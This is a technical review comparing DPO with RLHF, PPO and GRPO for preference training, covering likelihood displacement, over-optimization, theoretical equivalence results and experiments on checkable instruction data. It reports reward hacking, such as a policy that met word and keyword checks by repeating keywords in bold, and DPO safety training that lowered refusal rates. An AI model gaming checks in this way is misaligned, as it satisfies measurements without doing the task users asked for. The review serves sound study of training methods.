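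The drawback is that the target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and weakens it for pairs where one is clearly better. This seems a minor problem for the formatting set, where every pair has one response that passes and one that fails. It should matter more for the chat set, where one rejected response may be slightly dull and another nonsense.

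### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the probabilities of both responses fall. If training on "A over B" produced a policy that gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.05 and C 0.55, the loss on the pair would be 0.19, lower than the optimal policy's 0.31. Yet A would be less likely than under the reference model, and C, the worst response, would be the most likely. The average true reward would drop from 1.30 to 0.85.

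*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen responses' probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement happens here because a neural network computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so training can't adjust each response separately. If it could, a step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone, and A's probability would rise. At each position, the network produces an internal vector, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's output vector. To widen the gap between two tokens' scores, a training step moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

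Suppose the output vectors are fixed at (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes". The step for "No" over "Never" goes in the direction (0, 1), which is what remains after subtracting the two vectors and cancelling the part they share. This direction happens to point towards "Yes", so the step adds 2 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from "Never" and leaves "No" unchanged. As such steps accumulate, the probability of "Yes" rises and that of "No" falls.

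Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

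Their larger experiment tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and another model chose between them. DPO then had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
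| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Much of the training contrasted one refusal with another, and it shifted probability from refusals to harmful answers.

To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum for the rejected one. The score is

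$$\langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair was not a useful predictor. For the safety data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

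Displacement looks like a greater danger for the formatting set than for the chat set, since two samples from one model will often be nearly the same. Length may make it worse. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response in high-scoring pairs is often longer than the chosen one, and a maximum word count produces such pairs. Nobody has measured this on formatting data, though. Varied sources don't remove the problem either. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on both training and test data, and attributes it to the similarity of chosen and rejected responses in datasets such as UltraFeedback.

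A falling probability isn't always a bad sign. Razin and colleagues themselves infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has improved many models there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains why some decline is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over the reference model's samples, the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference model is a negative KL divergence, so it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the three-response example, this average is −0.25 at the optimal policy, even though that policy is better than the reference model.

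### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results also improve and then decline. In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues measured this on a targeted task, summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

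For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference, did best about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost at once. Models trained with IPO moved less at the same $\beta$, and at 6.9 billion parameters they showed little or no decline. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to RLHF also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well.

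Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these numbers could train well past the peak win rate, so it makes sense to judge sampled responses several times during a single pass through the data. Longer summaries don't fully explain the decline, since correcting for length didn't remove it. The decline also wasn't specific to summaries, as a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

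This happens because the loss doesn't determine a unique policy. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in one label and loses to it in another. If the reference model finds the two equally likely, any policy that gives them equal probability minimizes the loss. It could give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and leave 98% for a response that isn't in the data. A reward model is just as unconstrained on unseen responses, but in RLHF an error in a response's score can do harm only if the policy samples that response. In DPO the same network defines both the implicit reward and the policy, so a response whose implicit reward is too high also has too high a probability.

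The KL constraint is supposed to prevent such jumps, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is too weak in both RLHF and DPO. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. In the over-optimization example from the RLHF section, the probability of a bad response rose 850-fold, from 0.001 to 0.85, but the natural logarithm of 850 is only 6.7.

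Huang and colleagues' remedy adds a chi-squared penalty, which changes one line of the DPO loss. The implicit reward becomes $\beta$ times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, instead of $\beta$ times the logarithm alone. With $\beta = 0.1$, an 850-fold rise gives an implicit reward of 0.67 in ordinary DPO and about 86 in the modified version, so a modest preference in the data can no longer produce such a jump. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't in general give the same protection, even though that term kept refusals from falling in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

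### SimPO and KTO

SimPO and KTO mainly change what a developer needs to supply. SimPO doesn't need a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi describe its implicit reward as $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token, and say the loss includes a target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Averaging over tokens is meant to counter a bias towards long responses.

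KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) doesn't need paired responses. According to *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), its loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, and each training example is a single response marked as good or bad. This would make more of the formatting set's samples usable. If both of a model's responses to a prompt break the word limit, the checking program can't rank them, but KTO can train on both as bad examples.

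## When should the two methods give different results in theory?

DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, so under ideal conditions both methods arrive at the same policy. Theoretical work has shown that when those conditions fail, either method can have the advantage, depending on which condition fails.

### The ideal case

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods find the optimal policy under strong assumptions, which also make DPO's derivation exact. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer must have unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from the reference model, and training must find the exact minimum of each loss. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy model the optimal policy.

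*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for another condition for equivalence, that the reference model must not give chosen responses too low a probability relative to rejected ones. Suppose it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response by 2.7, which only raises its probability to 0.23, so the rejected response is still more likely. Both methods have this problem. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's expected loss is lowest at the same 0.23, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF ends up there. DPO also gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, whichever response is more likely under the reference model, although they argue that its training signal is weak for such pairs.

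### When the policy is too limited

A real network can't represent every possible distribution over responses. A small model can represent fewer than a large one, and freezing half the layers to save memory restricts the range further.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this effect with a three-response example. A request has two good answers, a list and a paragraph, each with a reward of 12, and a muddled mixture of the two with a reward of 0. The reference model finds all three equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter. Moving it in one direction raises the list's score and lowers the paragraph's by the same amount, while the mixture's score stays the same because it is halfway between them. At either end of the parameter's range, one good answer is 55 times as likely as the other.

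RLHF learns a reward for each of the three answers (the list, the paragraph and the mixture). It then turns the dial all the way to one end, because this takes the most probability away from the mixture. DPO leaves the dial in the middle because its labels balance out. Labels that prefer the list to the mixture push the dial toward one end, labels that prefer the paragraph to the mixture push it equally hard toward the other, and labels comparing the list with the paragraph are evenly split.

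| Policy | List | Paragraph | Mixture | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible without the restriction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 11.6 |
| RLHF with one dial | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 9.9 |
| DPO with one dial | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.0 |

RLHF stops producing the paragraph, which doesn't lower its reward. DPO is trained to match everyone's preferences between all three responses, and with only one adjustable parameter, the closest match is to leave the policy unchanged. In this example, the same happens even with a version of DPO that trains on fresh responses from the policy. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF is never worse than DPO when the reward model is good enough and only the policy is limited.

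The example relies on perfect symmetry, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call it degenerate. Their own example is less symmetrical and has a worse outcome. Take responses A, B and C with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, again equally likely under the reference model. The policy's one dial now raises A and lowers B by the same amount, and leaves C's score alone. With $\beta = 1$, the example works out as follows:

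| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| DPO, each pair compared equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

With equally frequent comparisons, DPO improves on the reference model but falls short of RLHF. When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Because B is labeled better than C, training raises B's probability, which this dial can only do by lowering A's. This happens even though the labels are correct and unlimited in number, and only the mix of comparisons has changed. A sufficiently flexible reward model would learn the same three rewards from either mix, as long as the data included some comparisons with A.

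### When the reward model is too limited

Shi and colleagues get the opposite result by restricting the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can now represent anything, but the reward model must give the mixture a score halfway between the scores of the list and the paragraph. Since the list and the paragraph are equally good, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then has nothing to maximize, and the policy stays at the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, and it finds the optimal policy. Whenever only the reward model is limited, RLHF can at best match DPO.

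Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT. But size alone doesn't determine which network is too weak, because scoring a finished response can be much easier than writing a good one.

When the policy and the reward model are both too limited, neither method is better in general. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward, the two methods produce the same policy. Otherwise either can do better, sometimes by luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model can represent only one preference, for the list over the paragraph, and that preference is wrong. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because optimizing for that preference happens to make the mixture less likely. In another construction, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF perform worse, because it overestimates the size of the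 rewards and the limited policy moves too far.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail. In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tested both methods in simulations with 500 comparisons. RLHF's advantage grew as preferences departed further from Bradley-Terry, but only with a large enough reward model. With a small one, both methods got worse by similar amounts.

### How many comparisons each method needs

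One method may need more data than the other even when both networks can represent the right answer. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time. Its probability for each token has to reflect the quality of the responses that could follow. Shi and colleagues write the target for a token as

$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(q(y_{t+1})/\beta\big)\big]$$

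The average is over the next tokens that the reference model might write, and at the last token, $q$ equals the reward of the whole response.

Suppose that after a certain opening word, the reference model writes a response with a reward of 2 half the time and one with a reward of 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the target for that word is 1.43. If the reference model wrote the better response 90% of the time, the target would be 1.91, although the rewards are the same. The policy therefore has to learn a quantity that depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. For a word limit, a reward model only needs to measure the length of the finished text, while the policy's probabilities at every word must depend on how long the rest is likely to be.

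This can destroy a helpful simplicity in the reward. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, described by $d$ features, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the learned reward differences is of order

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for reward learning,} \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

With 4,096 features, of which 41 (1%) matter, the first expression is one-twelfth of the second. In real rewards, a larger share of the features may matter. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of a reward model's features did. At those values, the factor of 12 falls to between 1.6 and 2.9, ignoring the constants that the theorem leaves out.

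The proof also requires an unusual kind of reward training that allows at most $k$ features to have nonzero weight. Finding the best $k$ among thousands is generally impractical. A practical alternative penalizes the total size of the weights, but its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which falls more slowly with more data. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. With that much data, the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. Ordinary reward model training uses neither the limit nor the penalty, and its guarantee is also $d/n$. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for a kind of reward learning that developers don't normally use, though the argument about harder targets may apply more widely.

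### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They used another GPT-2 model, trained to score harmlessness, as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

The results matched the theory. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. DPO also did better when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model.

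However, neither method was in its standard form. The DPO policy trained on its own fresh responses, and the RLHF runs used a regression loss instead of PPO. The comparison was also uneven when the reward model was limited, because DPO received preference probabilities computed from the true reward while RLHF relied on the limited model. Some of DPO's advantage probably came from these better labels. In an ordinary project, both methods would learn from the same stored comparisons.

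A separate test of data size did use stored comparisons, between 1,000 and 9,000 of them. One set recorded which response was better, and another recorded which was safer. On both, an explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the amount of data fell. This supports the prediction about small datasets, but the test measured the quality of the learned rewards and didn't train an RLHF policy with them.

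### What the data has to cover

The equivalence result assumes comparisons of every response that matters. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study what each method can guarantee with less. They measure coverage by how much more likely a policy makes a response than the reference model, which supplies the training responses:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

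A small $C$ means good coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. The loss in performance compared with the optimal policy is then at most of order

$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO,} \qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for RLHF}$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio for any policy. $C_{\text{near}}$ covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$. The ratio matters because an error on a rare response barely affects the average $\varepsilon$, but does a lot of damage if the trained policy produces that response a thousand times as often. RLHF limits such shifts with a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses, while DPO's loss has no such term.

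A small error in DPO's implicit reward can make the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Suppose the reference model writes only two of three possible responses, and DPO learns an implicit reward that is 0.01 too low for both. With $\beta = 0.1$, each response gets only 90.5% of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference model never writes, and this makes the divergence infinite. RLHF avoids this if its reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them. Song and colleagues note that RLHF would also fail in this example if the scores were unbounded.

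Neither guarantee is reassuring for a real language model. If the reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.5, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of about $10^{60}$. The bound for RLHF can also be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF's guarantee allows for a KL divergence of 20, so a response that the policy writes half the time could be about $10^{17}$ times as likely as under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that $C_{\text{near}}$ is reasonably small. Similarly, Huang and colleagues prove that KL divergence is too weak a constraint in both methods.

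Song and colleagues' theorem for PPO requires coverage of every policy near the reference model, and they conjecture that covering the optimal policy alone wouldn't be enough. Raheja and Pochhi understate this requirement when they summarize the theorem as needing coverage only of the optimal policy.

### A counterexample with three responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of responses 1 and 2, and 0 to response 3. The dataset has one pair, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2.

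| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy gives response 2 zero probability, even if it gives response 3 a probability of 0.9. RLHF can't produce this policy, because response 3 has zero probability under the reference model, and RLHF's optimal policy gives zero probability to any such response.

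The difference disappears if the reference model gives response 3 even a tiny probability, as real language models do. Suppose that probability is 0.001, taken equally from the other two responses. The reward model has no data on response 3 either, but if it happens to score response 3 higher than response 1 by 0.84, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ will also make response 3 nine times as likely as response 1. Rafailov and colleagues showed that every policy is optimal for some reward function if the reference model gives all responses nonzero probability. So the example can't prove that RLHF avoids policies that DPO might choose, unless something else limits the reward model.

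The example also doesn't show that DPO training would find the bad policy. If training could adjust each response's score separately, response 3 would become less likely than its initial 0.001. Gopalan and colleagues similarly question whether DPO would ever output the policy in Song and colleagues' construction.

Shared parameters in a neural network can move probability to responses outside the data, as the experiments on likelihood displacement showed. Xu and colleagues found a modest shift of this kind using small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept these responses unlikely, even though its reward model also overrated some of them.

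### What this suggests about narrow and broad data

None of these theorems is about narrow or broad instruction data, so any conclusion about breadth is an inference.

Reward learning should work well when responses are judged on a single simple criterion. In the formatting set, the score depends on a few properties of the response, and 5,000 pairs is within the range where Shi and colleagues found that explicit reward models performed better. Replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks the constraints would remove the error in learning them. If the constraints were all that mattered, this would be the case where RLHF is never worse than DPO. But users also care about the content, which the program doesn't measure.

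The chat set's four criteria, each a matter of degree, could be too hard for a small reward model to learn, which would favor DPO. But they also make the policy's task harder, and theory gives no general answer about which method is better when both networks are too weak. The sizes of the two networks, and how much of the policy the developer trains, may matter more than the breadth of the data.

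The mix of comparisons may also matter. If most pairs in a broad dataset contrast a mediocre response with a bad one, they resemble the comparisons between B and C that made DPO lower the probability of A. A developer could check how many pairs include a good response.

Coverage depends on the responses to each prompt, so a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee it. The chat set has 60,000 prompts but only two responses to each. Song and colleagues define $C$ as the worst case over all prompts, so adding prompts can never lower it. Sampling the responses from 17 models helps more directly, by making the two responses to each prompt less alike.

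What the model learns from one response can still carry over to others. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO finds the best response although the data doesn't contain it, because the responses share features. Suppose the data shows only that a 200-word answer beats a 300-word one, and the policy's scores change steadily with length. Training will then raise the probability of a 100-word answer most, and both answers in the data may become less likely. This improves the model if shorter answers are always better, but makes it worse if 200 words was the right length.

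## Which method does better on targeted data?

In theory, either method can do better, and in experiments on narrow tasks, RLHF has done better in some and DPO in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how well the experimenters tuned PPO and where they got DPO's preference pairs.

### Early wins for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and tested it on three tasks. In the narrowest, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening of a film review so that the review came out positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO gained the most at every KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward model errors to exploit, so it probably fell short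 because PPO didn't get close to the optimum of its objective.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and chose DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. At higher temperatures PPO's summaries got much worse, while DPO's held up better. People also compared the two models directly and chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, though two people who saw the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

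The third task, single-turn dialogue, provides little evidence about targeted data or about PPO. The prompts ranged from astrophysics to relationship advice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no setting at which it beat the base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead. DPO matched or beat it.

### A better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that poor settings had limited PPO's performance. They normalized the advantages, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The table shows how these changes affected a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The score is the share of introductory problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

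| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |

A developer who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes coding models much worse. On general dialogue, where the model scored 0.532 before PPO, the same three changes only raised the PPO score from 0.706 to 0.718. A poor early result for PPO may therefore reflect bad settings, and the settings matter far more on some tasks than on others.

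PPO beat DPO on safety with these settings. The SafeRLHF dataset has over 30,000 comparisons, each with one label for helpfulness and another for safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as the preferred one when both were safe, and the safer response as preferred otherwise. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored it with separate evaluation models. They measured helpfulness relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

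| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The plain DPO run was a bit unfair to DPO because its pairs came from other models, and it skipped the step Rafailov and colleagues recommend in that case, fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses. A similar step raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points, but PPO did far better without such a step.

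Narrowing the dataset by dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved the safety and helpfulness scores. Then dropping pairs in which both responses were safe made the model even safer but much less helpful, because those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the label.

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and training repeats. This method matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Matching on safety alone is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. On a general dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and ordinary DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

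For code, test cases supplied the feedback, so PPO needed no learned reward model. On APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the model generated five programs per problem, and the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response.

| Code Llama size | Before | Iterative DPO | PPO |
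|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

DPO lowered the score at every size, and PPO helped only the two larger models. On CodeContests, a harder set, the 34-billion-parameter model started at 15.2%. PPO raised this to 22.4%, iterative DPO cut it to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO cut it to zero. The model trained with ordinary DPO often wrote meaningless snippets.

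A score of zero looks more like a collapsed training run than a limit of the method. Djuhera and colleagues raised a Llama model's HumanEval score by 13 points with DPO on coding pairs. A newer comparison, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gap, with both methods improving scores. It applied DPO's loss to programs the model had just generated and used the same test cases for GRPO. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from 62.4% to 66.3% with DPO's loss and to about 66.5% with GRPO. On the introductory APPS problems, a smaller model went from 20.5% to 21.7% with DPO's loss and to between 23.3% and 23.6% with GRPO, depending on how GRPO rewarded partial success.

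### Instructions that a program can check

Pyatkin and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the formatting set. IFEval, the usual test of this skill, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Many models do well on it partly because their developers trained them on the same 25 types. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A short Python function checks each constraint.

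One study trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 31,751 prompts with either DPO or GRPO. The same functions sorted responses into pairs for DPO and computed rewards for GRPO. The study also repeated the comparison starting from a version of the model already trained with DPO on general data.

| Starting model | Test | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 |
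| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| General DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| General DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, but its lead varied. Starting from the supervised model, it led by about 48 prompts on IFEval and about 10 on IFBench. From the other starting point, its IFBench lead was only 4 prompts, which is small enough to be chance. GRPO was clearly better at the types of constraint in its training data, but it is much less certain that it was better at new ones.

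GRPO also got its rewards here from a program rather than a learned reward model. These verifiable rewards contained none of the errors that a reward model would have made about the constraints. The result therefore favors reinforcement learning when a developer has such a program, but it doesn't show that RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same 31,751 pairs would have beaten DPO.

The training responses also differed. DPO's pairs came from five other models, while GRPO trained on the policy's own responses, 16 per prompt in the usual setup. DPO's $\beta$ was 5, compared with Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1. With the standard loss, a pair's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.27 once training had raised the odds of the chosen response by 22%, so the policy would stay very close to where it started. A $\beta$ of 5 would be much less restrictive if the loss averaged over tokens. These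 choices may explain some of the gap on IFEval.

Using the same prompts also limited GRPO. A prompt could enter the shared set only if one of the five models had met all its constraints, which favored easy prompts. Of the prompts that models got fully right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. GRPO can otherwise attempt any prompt that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues' best GRPO run from the general DPO model reached 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. Other settings may have differed too, but the 14-point rise on IFBench is far larger than any gap between the methods in the table.

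Training on a wider variety of constraints helped within the narrow skill. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types of constraint for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. The full combination gave the best IFEval score. More variety also helped on IFBench, although the number of IFEval types mattered less there. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt beat training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

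The experiments also varied the numbers in the constraints. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well or better. So if users of the report-writing tool will ask for 300 to 500 words, its training prompts should probably also include limits below 300 and above 500. These experiments all used GRPO, so DPO might benefit less.

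### What the checks leave out

GRPO's gains came with a drop on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers to ordinary requests. The best run that started from the general DPO model fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. One training prompt asked how a flower shop should price its plants, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The policy just repeated the keywords in bold.

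This is over-optimization again, but against a program that measured the constraints correctly. To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. A response that earned a positive reward from the checks gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. A response that earned nothing from the checks got no bonus, regardless of its reward model score.

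| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO with checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but lost over half of the gain on IFEval and three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some of this may be due to a shorter run, since the mixed model trained for 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000. *RLMR* (2025) reports a better tradeoff for creative writing, where GRPO with a mixture of constraint checks and a writing-quality reward model beat GRPO with either alone.

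DPO can make a model worse on a measurable criterion, such as length, when the preferred responses in its training pairs score worse on that criterion. If judges prefer thorough reports that break their word limits, for example, the model learns to break word limits. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, call this constraint drift and show that, for small updates, it depends on the balance between these conflicting pairs and pairs where the label and the criterion agree. Giving the conflicting pairs less weight reduced drift in all four domains they tested and kept most of what the model learned about preferences. A developer can count the conflicting pairs before training, because the program that checks the constraint can score both responses.

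### Better pairs for DPO

Some of GRPO's lead on checkable instructions disappears when DPO is trained on better preference pairs. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) change one constraint in an instruction to control how the acceptable responses to the two versions overlap. For "at most 100 words", the changed version might be "at most 150 words", "80 to 150 words" or "at least 200 words". They then look for responses that satisfy one version but violate the other.

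A 60-word response meets "at most 100 words" but not "80 to 150 words", and a 130-word response meets only the second. The two responses can therefore form two pairs with opposite labels, one for each instruction. To fit both pairs, a policy has to learn to use the length limit in the instruction, because learning that shorter is better would fit only the first.

Li and colleagues compared this with rejection sampling, which simply pairs a response that passes with one that fails, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. Both datasets had 12,000 pairs. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored as follows:

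| Pairs | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 26.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| Related instructions | 90.7 | 32.0 |

Ordinary pairs gave a small gain on IFEval and none on IFBench, while the better pairs raised IFEval by almost 20 points. The high IFEval score makes the method look better than it is, because Li and colleagues trained on 433 IFEval prompts and tested on the remaining 108, which have the same types of constraint. When they started from IFBench's training prompts instead, IFEval rose to 82.2 and IFBench to 34.9. They don't compare DPO with GRPO on the same base model, so their results don't show which method is better. But their results do show that how a developer builds the pairs can matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO did in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

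Yamashita and colleagues compared the methods directly, on Pyatkin and colleagues' training data. Unlike standard DPO, their version trains on fresh responses from the policy, and it counts one response as better only if that response meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If each response meets a constraint that the other breaks, they form no pair.

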